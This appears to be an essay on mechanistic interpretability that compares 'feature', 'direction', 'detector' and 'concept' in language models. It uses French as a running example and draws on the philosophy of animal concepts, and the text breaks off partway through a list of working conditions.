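# When a Model Feature Can Be Called a Concept: The Evidence of Invariance and Reuse

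## What "feature", "direction", "detector" and "concept" each assert

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks by studying their internal computations. Most of this research now concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which predict how a text continues. Engineers design the training procedure for such a model, but the procedure sets billions of numbers, and nobody chooses what each one is for. Researchers have to work that out afterwards. When they find a part with a recognisable function they name it, so the literature describes truth directions, curve detectors and a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

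The nouns in those names differ in meaning, although papers often use them interchangeably. "Concept" is the strongest claim. If a language model has a concept of French, in anything like the human sense, then it has one internal representation that stands for French in both a sonnet and a parking notice, and it uses that representation when it translates, names the language of a text and chooses its own next word. Calling something a "direction" for French is a claim only about where French texts lie in a space of numbers. French is a good test case because anyone with access to a model's internals can make a vector that separates French from English text, and such a vector is easy to overrate.

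### How researchers read and change activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which in a mid-sized model is a list of several thousand numbers. In the transformer, the design that almost all current language models share, the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that reached them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the step at layer l as

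hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₗ)

where h′ₗ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call the numbers in it, like the numbers inside the modules, activations. From the last layer's vector the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each token has an output vector of its own, and the larger the dot product of that vector with h, the likelier the token.

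A neuron is a single coordinate. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, typically reserve the word for layers where something in the architecture, such as a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately, makes the coordinates special. The residual stream has no such feature of the architecture. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate there to mean anything by itself. Even where neurons are special, many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular vectors, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more properties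 than it has neurons, with some interference between them that stays small as long as few of the properties occur together. They demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models.

Researchers often train a linear probe to find out whether a model's activations contain information about a property of the input. They collect activations h from inputs with and without the property, then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. If the probe also works on new inputs, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property. This result doesn't show whether the model itself computes that sum or anything like it.

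A probe needs someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few vectors out of a large learned dictionary. In the version that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe, the encoding and decoding steps are

z = ReLU(TopK(E(x − b₁) + b₂))

x̂ = Dz + b₃

Here E and D are learned matrices and the three b's are learned constants. The list z can be longer than x, but TopK keeps only its K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU zeroes any negative ones that remain. Training minimises ‖x̂ − x‖², the squared distance between the original and its reconstruction. Each entry of z is a latent. Each latent has its own column of D, which is multiplied by the latent's value and added into the reconstruction. Training doesn't name the latents, so researchers usually use another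 language model to name them. They show it texts on which a latent is high and texts on which it is low, ask what the high ones have in common, and then check whether the answer predicts the latent's value on further texts. Researchers disagree about whether latents are the right units to look for.

All of this only involves reading the activations. To learn what a part of the model does, researchers also change it and observe the output. In steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv for some strength α, or they fix a latent at a chosen value. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation, copy some of the activations from one run into the same place in the other, and check whether the output shifts toward that of the run they copied from. In ablation, they remove a component's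 contribution.

### "Feature": a property, or the thing that carries it

Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for a property of its input. A model's French feature could be something in layer 14 or something in the text the model is reading. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on interpretability, collects examples of both uses from two of the field's founding papers. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside the network, but in the same article they described neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are things in a picture. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, but at one point they count curve detectors themselves as a feature.

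Philosophers commonly distinguish the content of a representation, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the physical or computational item that does the representing. On a map, the coastline is the content and the ink is the vehicle. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply the distinction to neural networks and argue that it separates two research questions. The first is which contents a model represents, for example whether it represents the language of its input or only the statistics of its letters. The second is which vehicle carries a given content, and one of their examples is the language of an input. An answer to either question can leave the other open. If a model reliably replies in the language of the question, it must register that language somehow, which is evidence about content but doesn't show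 which layers, neurons or directions carry it.

Elhage and colleagues found "feature" hard to define and considered three working definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature. They thought this was too broad, since *cat* and *car* seem to be features in a way that *cat plus car* does not. The second limits features to properties that humans understand, which would exclude any chemical regularity that a protein-folding model might discover before chemists do. They tentatively settled on the third, which defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because for most properties nobody has a sufficiently large network to examine.

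Later authors have not agreed on what "feature" means. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, treats features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be split into simpler factors. Peng and colleagues use the word for any single number in a layer's output, whether or not it means anything, and call a feature "interpretable" if it tracks one describable characteristic. Barez and colleagues require more. They define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" that concept's presence or expression. The choice of definition changes how many features are counted. An SAE with 16,000 latents has 16,000 features under Peng and colleagues' usage, but under Barez and colleagues' definition it has none until someone shows that a particular latent predicts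 something and that changing it changes what the model does.

The survey's definition is the most useful of these for the vehicle because it comes with a test. Applied to French, it requires that a structure's activation rise with French text and that raising or lowering it make the model's output more or less French. The structure need not be the only one that meets these requirements. Barez and colleagues note that a vector that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be one of several structures that matter for refusal, and the others may remain undiscovered.

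### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

The commonest recipe for a direction takes one line. Collect activations from a positive class and a negative class, average each, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) applies this method to arguments that a model judges valid or invalid, using activations from the last token before the answer. It sorts the arguments by the model's judgments rather than by their actual validity because it studies the model's "beliefs". For French, one would average activations over French texts and, separately, over English texts.

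Subtracting one group's mean activation from another's always gives a vector, even when the groups are random halves of the same dataset. A vector that separates the groups well may still partly reflect a difference other than the intended one. Suppose that French text adds a vector a to the activations, that legal text adds a vector b, and that 80 per cent of the French sample is legal prose but only 20 per cent of the English sample is. The French mean then contains a + 0.8b and the English mean contains 0.2b. The difference is a + 0.6b, so a good part of this "French vector" represents legal prose.

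A claim about a direction has to mean more than that a vector exists. In a linear representation, as Elhage and colleagues define it, each property fᵢ has a fixed vector Wᵢ, and when several properties are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The property can be a very complicated function of the text; only the step from properties to activations has to be linear. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks store properties this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also describe a distinction, proposed by others, between a strong version, on which all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, on which some are. There is evidence against the strong version: language models appear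 to represent the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and one family of recurrent networks encodes a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version has plenty of supporting examples, but it is so loose that Lee and colleagues reasonably doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis.

The most influential attempt at precision came from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept through counterfactual pairs, that is, pairs of output words that differ in one respect and in nothing else. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, "king" and "roi" in language. If γ(y) is the output vector of a word y, then a concept has a linear representation when

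γ(Y₁) − γ(Y₀) = αv, with α > 0

for every pair (Y₀, Y₁) that instantiates it: the differences all point the same way and vary only in length. Two concepts are causally separable if each can change while the other stays put, as gender and language can in the set "king", "queen", "roi", "reine". Park and colleagues then connect this picture to probing, where one measures a property along a vector, and to steering, where one changes it by adding a vector. The link is a special inner product, ⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′, in which Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. Dividing by the covariance compensates for the fact that word vectors spread out far more along some axes than along others, and under this measure causally separable concepts should come out perpendicular.

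The result is narrower than its citations suggest. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs concern only the last layer, just before the model turns a vector into word probabilities, so they don't support claims about layer 14. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that the method covers only two-way contrasts between single tokens, which excludes truthfulness because no such pairs exist for it. It also notes that one pair can fit several concepts, as "king" and "queen" differ in first letter as well as gender. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically around 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so nearly all pairs of vectors are close to perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges the geometric findings of Park and colleagues along these lines,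 and Lee and colleagues cite follow-up work in which rescaling by the covariance made even random vectors almost perpendicular. Angles also depend on the choice of inner product, since stretching the space along one axis changes them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

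Whether something is linear also depends on how one describes the content. Lee and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Probes on the same network for whether the stone was *mine* or *yours*, from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99 per cent. The activations were the same in both experiments, so the first probes did poorly because of a poor guess about the content, not because the network lacked a linear representation of the board.

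In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether translation between two languages corresponds to a direction in a model's output space. For each of the 28 pairings of eight languages, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of translated words, using only words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. To avoid circularity, they tested each word pair against a direction computed from the other pairs. In Qwen3-4B, the model they report in most detail, the projections of random word differences centred near zero, while those of English–French differences were clearly shifted towards positive values and those of Dutch–Swedish differences less so. They concede that directions can be nearly perpendicular as an artefact of high dimension and rescaling, so they look at which directions overlap. The overlaps follow linguistic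 kinship, which chance would not produce. The claim that English to French is approximately a direction in this model's output space is therefore well supported.

### Detectors and selective response

The word "detector" came into use with image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues describe an ideal network in which each neuron fires only when one visual property, such as a left-facing curve, is present. They point to neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that come close. Some researchers doubted such readings, and others responded by studying a few neurons in great detail, especially the curve detectors, to establish beyond dispute that at least these detect what they are named for. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, instead tested units on a large scale. It compared the image regions where each unit was most active with regions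 that people had outlined and labelled, and counted the unit as a detector for a label if the overlap was large enough.

Calling something a detector is a claim about when it is active. It must respond when the property is present, including in its unusual forms (coverage), and stay inactive when the property is absent (specificity). Barez and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imagined neuron for "blue" whose activation is large and positive whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Before saying that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue, they also require that manipulating it shift the output towards or away from blue things. This further condition is about how the model uses the neuron, and a neuron can be a detector without meeting it.

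A vector can separate French from English very well and still be a poor detector of French. Suppose it fires on every French text and on 2 per cent of the others. It scores 99 per cent on a balanced test, but in a corpus where one text in fifty is French, about half of the texts it fires on are not French. The bigger problem is that the other texts may be in languages the vector was not fitted to exclude. A vector fitted to French and English, for example, was not fitted to tell French from Italian. Marinov and colleagues ran a relevant check by projecting passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia onto their directions. As expected, directions involving French or Spanish separated the two sets of passages strongly, and the German–English direction hardly separated them. But the Italian–Portuguese direction also separated them to some degree. Marinov and colleagues read this as a trace of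 shared linguistic structure, and they are probably right. Even so, a high projection on a direction named after two languages does not show that either language is present.

A detector claim can also hold where a direction claim fails. If the activations of French texts cluster tightly around one point and those of all other texts are scattered evenly around it, distance from that point identifies French perfectly, yet the two averages coincide and the difference of means is zero. This is an extreme case, but Lee and colleagues list research in which a property is marked by closeness to a centre rather than position along a line. Since either claim can hold without the other, more evidence for one does not establish the other, and the two are not successive stages on the way to "concept".

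### Concepts as labels and concepts as representations

Much of the literature uses "concept" for something the researcher defines. The classic example is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced for image classifiers. To study stripes, an analyst collects photos of striped objects and a set of random photos, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. The analyst can then check, for each of a set of zebra pictures, whether a small step along that vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which it would.

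In this procedure, the photos define the concept. The user assumes the concept of stripes from the start, and a separate classifier draws a boundary through the network's activations. The vector also changes with the choice of random photos. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studies this variation, and *α-TCAV* (2026) accounts for it by treating the vectors as random variables. Both keep the original definition of the concept as whatever the positive examples have in common. Strictly, it is whatever distinguishes them from the negative examples, which may include cloth if most of the striped objects are shirts.

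Some language-model research defines a concept with a phrase instead of photos. Peng and colleagues define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and "operationalize concepts via natural language descriptions". Their examples include cats, the Byzantine Empire, a person named Katie or Kathryn, and "something that ends in 'it'". *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses the word in an even weaker sense. It measures how strongly a concept is expressed by the probability that the model gives to tokens that verbalise it. Refusal, for instance, should raise the probability of words like "cannot" and "won't". If r is a vector that picks out those tokens and Δp is the change that an intervention causes in the output probabilities, then the effect on the concept is rᵀΔp. This measure would hardly register a refusal phrased in other words.

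This sense of the word is fine for some purposes. Peng and colleagues want SAEs to suggest hypotheses, such as which characteristics of a headline predict how many people click on it, and for that they only need a readable phrase that fits the texts. They are using the network to sort headlines, so it doesn't matter whether the network uses the latent for anything else. Readers go wrong when they treat the label as a discovery about the model, and conclude from a latent marked "French" that the model has a concept of French.

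That conclusion needs the strong sense. Barez and colleagues come near it when they define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different instances or contexts. Their example is the word "bank". The surrounding sentence determines whether it means a riverside or a financial institution, but once that is settled, the concept of a financial institution should be recognisably the same in a news report and in a novel. They add that a concept need not have a human description, since a network may divide its inputs in ways people have no words for. In the label sense, by contrast, the description comes first and the network may have nothing that matches it.

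The survey requires a concept to be stable and reusable, but a feature only has to predict the concept and influence its expression. A structure could do both on only one kind of text and in one task. For example, a vector would qualify if its activation rose on French newspaper prose and it made the next word more likely to be French. To call that vector a representation of French in the strong sense, one would want evidence that it also works on French text messages without accents and on French comments in computer code, and that the model relies on it both to translate and to name the language. Philosophers dispute whether even that is enough.

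Marinov and colleagues found that the English–French direction also holds for word pairs that were not used to compute it. For many of their contrasts, adding the direction to the activations shifted the odds of the corresponding words, which is some evidence that it is a feature in the survey's sense. However, it gave only limited control over whole generated texts. This could be because other mechanisms mainly determine the model's output language, or merely because adding one fixed vector is a crude way to intervene. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. They did not set out to test reuse across tasks.

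The strong sense of "concept" also doesn't include the other claims. It doesn't require a direction. If a model uses the same circle of weekdays for calendars, timetables and diary entries, the circle is as good a candidate for a concept as any line. The strong sense can even conflict with the claim that a feature is a detector. Suppose a user asks, entirely in English, for a sentence to be translated into French. An ideal detector of French text would be inactive because the input contains no French, but a representation of French that serves several tasks should be active because the model is about to need it. Activity on this request would therefore count against calling the feature a "detector" and in favour of calling it a "concept".

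| Word | What it asserts | Least evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature (content) | The model registers this property of the input | Behaviour or a probe tracks the property on new inputs, with correlated properties held fixed | Tracking falls to chance once the correlated properties no longer vary with it |
| Feature (vehicle) | This internal item carries the property and affects the output | The item's activation predicts the property, and changing the item changes related behaviour | Changing the item has no more effect than changing a random one |
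| Direction | The property varies along one vector, the same for all inputs | Differences between new matched pairs line up with the vector, and random differences do not | New pairs line up no better than random ones, or a circle or cluster fits better |
| Detector | The item is active when the property is present and quiet when it is absent | Responses on a broad sample that includes near misses and rare forms | Regular activity on near misses, or silence on ordinary cases |
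| Concept (label sense) | A description or example set fits the item | The description predicts the item's activation on new inputs | The prediction fails |
| Concept (strong sense) | One representation keeps its content across presentations and serves different tasks | The same item responds across changes of wording and format, and interventions on it affect several tasks in the way its content would lead one to expect | Different presentations or tasks turn out to depend on different items |

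## What theories of concepts require of a representation

Psychologists who study animals have had a dispute much like the one over language models. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck a key only when a photograph showed people. The birds learned quickly and then sorted photographs they had never seen. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) extended this to trees, water and a particular person. They made the task harder by including pictures that showed only part of a tree or a tree far away, and pictures of near misses, such as celery or a vine climbing a wall. The pigeons still sorted them well. No single visual element separated the two sets, so Herrnstein and colleagues suggested that the birds relied on what Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, in which the members of a group overlap in many features without all sharing one.

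Other researchers widely cited these results as proof that pigeons have concepts. If they were right, a reliable detector of French would be enough to show that a language model has the concept of French. Most theorists of concepts require more than reliable detection, though they disagree about what else is needed.

### Sorting things and recognising them as something

Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, argued that having a concept requires more than sorting things correctly. A person can learn to pick out distributors, a part of older car engines, from other engine parts by their shape. The person may sort perfectly without knowing what a distributor does, and we would not say that they have the concept. Allen and Hauser therefore distinguish recognising an X, which requires only correct sorting, from recognising something *as* an X, which requires a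 representation of X that is separate from the perceptual features used to identify Xs. Someone who knows what distributors do has such a representation, and can accept a distributor with an unfamiliar shape or reject a dummy that only looks like one.

Their other example is an ant, *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, whose workers carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile. The workers detect the dead by the smell of a few products of decay, including oleic acid. They will also carry away almost anything that an experimenter has daubed with oleic acid, including a live nestmate. In an undisturbed nest only dead ants smell of oleic acid, so the workers do recognise dead ants, but nothing in their behaviour requires a representation of death. Humans accept many kinds of evidence of death and can revise what they accept. For example, they stopped treating a missing pulse as conclusive after cardiopulmonary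 resuscitation was introduced.

Pigeons may be more like the ants than their scores suggested. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) concluded that pigeons probably reduce such picture categories to a few visual features. If so, their success with near misses shows only that the celery and vines lacked the features the birds were using.

Allen and Hauser proposed two behavioural signs of a concept. An animal should be able to get information from different kinds of evidence and use it in a range of situations, and it should be able to change what it treats as evidence. To illustrate the first, they imagined an experiment on vervet monkeys, whose mothers look towards the sound when their own infant gives a distress call. Researchers would play a dead infant's recorded call to its mother from a hidden speaker. If she looks up as before, she gives no evidence of a concept of death. If she starts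 searching, she may think that the infant is nearby. If she does nothing, something she learned by other means has stopped her from responding to the same sound. Allen and Hauser considered this last outcome the most telling, but they admitted that the mother may not have heard the call.

The usual test of generalisation changes the stimulus and looks for the same response. The vervet experiment does the reverse, keeping the stimulus the same and looking for a different response. Both tests matter for language models, because people can express the same content in different words and a word can have more than one meaning.

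In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Colin Allen centred his account of concepts on error correction. According to his conditions, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*, one may reasonably attribute a concept of X to an organism if it systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs, can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and can learn to discriminate better as a result. The first condition is easy to meet, since even a rather poor detector can tell some Xs from some non-Xs. Allen relies instead on error detection, which he thinks requires an internal representation that deserves to be called a concept. That seems too strong, because an ant that put down any "corpse" that struggled would be detecting its own mistakes with only two detectors and a rule. It would be harder for such a simple mechanism to meet the further condition of learning from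 those mistakes.

### Recombination

When the biologist Irene Pepperberg showed Alex, an African grey parrot she had trained, a red block and a red key and asked "What's same?", he answered "color". He could also answer such questions about objects he had not met before. To do this, he had to represent an object's colour separately from its shape. The pigeon experiments did not require this, since a pigeon trained on trees needs only one response to the whole photograph. Most probing experiments on language models do not require it either.

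Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, summarises an account of concepts that Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels built on Alex's performance. On this account, an animal that has a concept of red must also have concepts of a contrasting colour and of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square. The shapes must combine with the colours but not with each other. Newen and Bartels call this a minimal semantic net. They also require some independence from the stimulus, meaning that the animal can pick out a thing's colour even when nothing makes the colour stand out. Boge pairs their account with an example from Elisabeth Camp, who imagines a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. The natural explanation is that the dog represents the individuals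 separately from the roles and can combine them in different ways.

Gareth Evans had turned this idea into a general requirement in 1982. According to his Generality Constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G, for any property G they have a concept of, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* they can think about. If I can think that a sonnet is French and that a parking notice is rude, I must also be able to think that the notice is French and that the sonnet is rude. A creature that could register French sonnets but nothing else as French would not have a concept of French. Recombination also lets a thinker form many thoughts from few concepts. With concepts of 20 things and 30 properties, one can think 600 simple thoughts.

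In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a related observation to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a pattern they called systematicity. They explained it by supposing that the two thoughts have the same parts, arranged differently. Fodor inferred that thinking takes place in an inner language. In Bernardo Aguilera Dreyse's summary of the view, the words of this language express concepts and its sentences express propositions. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network without such parts could just as well learn only one of the two thoughts, so it would learn both only by luck.

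One reply is that a medium can have recombinable parts without resembling language. Camp points out that maps have structure and rules and allow any number of new arrangements, although they cannot easily express a thought such as "all dogs are dangerous". Current language models handle both sentences about John and Mary without trouble, but they were trained on enormous numbers of sentences of both forms, so their success does not show that they represent John in the same way in each.

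The linear view of activations, which treats a vector as a sum of directions for the properties present, only partly meets the requirement of systematicity. Addition makes new combinations easy to form, but a sum does not record order. If a model added directions for John, Mary and loving, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would produce the same vector. To distinguish them, the model needs something more, such as storing the two names at different positions in the text, or having one direction for John as lover and another for John as beloved. The second solution works for these sentences, but what the model learns about John in one role may not be available in the other. Finding a direction for John is therefore not enough to establish systematicity; one must also show that the model uses it in both roles.

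### The same thing under different presentations

Ruth Millikan gives concepts a different job. A creature has to keep track of the same thing across many encounters, so that it can use today what it learned last week. A French teacher may identify French by its sound, by the accents on a printed page or by the label on a textbook, and she can use what she knows about French in each case. In a modest example from animal research, male and female Diana monkeys give different-sounding alarm calls for the same predator, and Klaus Zuberbühler and colleagues found that other Diana monkeys treat the two calls as synonyms.

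On this view, a thing can be identified in any number of ways. Psychologists spent decades trying to establish what information people use to categorize things. They first proposed definitions, and later prototypes (sets of typical properties), a few stored exemplars, and small theories of what makes a thing what it is. Theories explain why children say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and act like a cat. According to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers now generally accept that people use all of these except definitions in different situations, even for the same subject matter. Edouard Machery concluded that there are no such things as concepts. The entry instead follows Millikan in separating the concept, a representation that refers to something, from the thinker's conceptions, the various pieces of information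 that the concept gives access to.

This distinction affects how to interpret a failure of invariance. Suppose one item in a model responds to the name "Paris" and another to "the capital of France". The model may lack a unified representation of Paris, or it may have two concepts of one thing, as the Babylonian astronomers had two concepts of Venus without realising that both referred to the same planet. The two items may also be different conceptions that lead to a common concept in a later layer. Deciding between these possibilities would require finding out whether information the model receives under one description affects what it does under the other.

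### Being wrong

A person can misapply a concept. In a well-known philosophical example, someone believes that arthritis can occur in muscles as well as joints. When he says he has arthritis in his thigh, he is wrong about arthritis, rather than right about some other ailment that affects both joints and muscles. So his concept cannot simply refer to whatever he applies it to.

The ants show why this is difficult. Carrying off a live nestmate is a mistake if their response represents death but not if it represents oleic acid, and their behaviour is the same either way. An SAE latent that usually fires on French and occasionally on Catalan poses the same problem. We can describe it as a French latent that makes errors or as a "French or Catalan" latent that makes none, and we cannot tell which description is right by collecting more records of when it fires.

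Philosophers have proposed several sources for a standard of error. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the view that it is enough for other people to be able to judge one's applications of a concept as right or wrong. Beckmann and Queloz think language models plausibly meet this condition. Users can judge a model's answers, but they don't assess the latents in layer 14. On a second view, which Millikan shares, an internal state has a function if selection has preserved it for its effects, as hearts have the function of pumping blood. A state whose function is to represent X is in error when it responds to Y. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that training is the right kind of selection process, so the internal states of language models can have functions and therefore be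 in error.

I think that is the better answer for networks, but it leaves the function of a particular item to be worked out. A rough measure is possible. Let L(c) be the model's average prediction error on texts of kind c, and L₋(c) its error on the same texts after researchers have removed the item's contribution. Then

Δ(c) = L₋(c) − L(c)

is positive where the item helps and negative where it does harm. If Δ is positive on French and negative on Catalan, the Catalan activations are mistakes by the standard that shaped the item during training. If it is positive on both, the item probably has a wider content than "French". The measure is crude, since removing an item can disrupt a model for unrelated reasons, but it does not depend on the label that the researcher prefers.

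### The dispute over neural networks

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a language model can have a functional analogue of conceptual understanding. They reason that a model predicts text better if it can recognise the same thing under different descriptions, so training favours a single representation that all the descriptions lead to. As evidence, they cite a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's models. They consider the objection that any system that predicts data well must contain variables that correlate with whatever produced the data, so a correlation with the bridge does not make a feature *about* the bridge. In reply, they require that the feature contribute causally to the model's behaviour concerning the bridge, and that the model use it in a way that explains its success at its tasks. Williams and colleagues likewise describe representations as internal components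 whose function is to carry information and thereby drive appropriate behaviour.

Beckmann and Queloz's evidence meets only the first half of that requirement. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model produced claims that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the output. But the feature never reaches that level without intervention, and claiming to be a bridge is not a success that needs explaining. Better evidence would be that weakening the feature within its normal range made the model worse at questions about the bridge but not at others.

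The argument from training is also weaker than it looks, because a model could meet the same demand with a separate mechanism for each kind of description. Beckmann and Queloz themselves stress that models use sophisticated mechanisms alongside shallow ones. A model could have an excellent representation of French and still answer some questions about French without using it.

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) accepts in principle that neural networks can have concepts. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which for a network includes inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. He sees some evidence that networks learn such relations. For example, a network trained to classify scenes developed a unit for planes that helped it recognise both airfields and hangars.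 But he worries about how researchers decide which concept they have found, because they specify it through examples, and any set of examples fits more than one concept. A unit that people label "plane" may instead respond to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". Methods that choose the best match from a fixed list of labels can also fail because the right label may not be on the list.

Räz relates the first problem to W. V. O. Quine's argument that no amount of pointing settles what a word refers to. In its general form, that argument applies equally to people, so it gives no special reason to doubt networks. The practical problem is easier to solve. Testing the network on a wooden plane and a barred metal tube would distinguish the two readings, and Räz recommends synthetic datasets and combinations of methods for this reason. This remedy works only against alternatives that someone has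 thought of, and their number grows quickly. Ten properties that may each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and natural photographs contain only a small, biased selection of them. Some properties also always occur together. Every triangle has three angles and three sides, so no picture could show whether a network represents the angles or the sides. Finding out would require examining how the network uses the representation, for instance whether it goes on to count corners or edges.

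*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) offers a definition that includes such use. A part U of a model represents a concept C if U is active for instances of C, and if removing or manipulating U removes or changes the role of C in the model's predictions. This is clearer than most definitions in the field, but it is too easy to satisfy. The whole network would count as representing every concept, because it is active for every instance of every concept and removing it removes every concept's role. To exclude this case, the definition must also require that U is inactive for things that are not instances of C, and that removing U leaves the model's other abilities largely intact.

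Using this definition, Freiesleben finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts. In transfer learning, engineers reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, and he takes the success of this practice to show that the parts capture something general. Its success shows that the parts are useful, but engineers usually retrain the network for the new task, which may change the parts' content. Adversarial examples are evidence against networks learning human concepts. For instance, a classifier labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to see. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that humans don't use, such as textures typical of sweaters.

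He is much more sceptical about single units. He mainly criticises Network Dissection, whose overlap score is the area that a unit's active region shares with the labelled object, divided by the total area that the two cover. The best units that Network Dissection displayed scored at most 0.30, and it counted a unit as a detector from 0.04 upwards. For two regions of equal size that share a fraction p of their area, the score is p/(2 − p), so 0.30 corresponds to an overlap of about 46 per cent and 0.04 to less than 8 per cent. The 0.04 threshold is very low, even though the method is a little harsher than these percentages suggest. It uses only a unit's very highest activations, and a unit that fired only on the wings of planes would score badly even if it never made a mistake.

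Freiesleben adds that one network had up to 37 units for "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by only around 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. These figures count against the claim that one unit carries the concept. He also infers that removing all 37 would probably do little damage. That doesn't follow if the units back each other up, because the network could then do without any one of them but not without the whole group. He lists Räz among those who find the evidence for single units compelling, although Räz writes that networks do not represent concepts only in individual neurons. Most of Freiesleben's evidence comes from image classifiers, and he expects generative models to be better candidates.

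Boge prefers the term "functional concept proxy". Relative to a set of tasks T, a proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept would in every task in T, but fails to do so in some task outside T. He is cautious about attributing concepts to networks partly because using a concept can involve conscious imagery. People sometimes reach a conclusion by varying an imagined triangle, which a network without imagery could not do. His other reason is what he calls plasticity. Students who start an epigenetics course knowing little more than the word can keep connecting the concept to new ones almost without limit. A network is trained on a single objective, which Boge considers insufficient for such flexibility.

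The second reason is less convincing for language models than for the image classifiers that Boge discusses at length. Predicting text is a single mathematical objective, but doing it well takes grammar, arithmetic, geography and much else. Boge also acknowledged that attributing concepts to networks might become far more defensible with models that take several kinds of input, and models that handle both text and images have since become common.

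Boge's definition is hard to apply conclusively, because no finite series of tests can rule out failure on an untried task. It is also very permissive about simple systems. Boge grants that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for *person*, since its designers built one in. The reference to T is worth keeping, because a claim that a model has a concept should come with a list of the tasks used to test it.

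### Working conditions for calling a representation a concept

These arguments support six conditions, which I state using French as the example. They apply whether the representation is a single latent, a direction or a pattern spread over several layers.

- **Specificity.** The representation is inactive when French is relevant to neither the text nor the task, even for near misses such as Catalan. The reference to the task allows for an English request to translate something into French.
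- **Coverage.** It responds to French in its unusual forms as well as its common ones.
- **Invariance.** It makes the same contribution when the wording or format changes and the content does not. An item could respond to all French text and still fail here, if later layers treated its activity differently in prose and in code.
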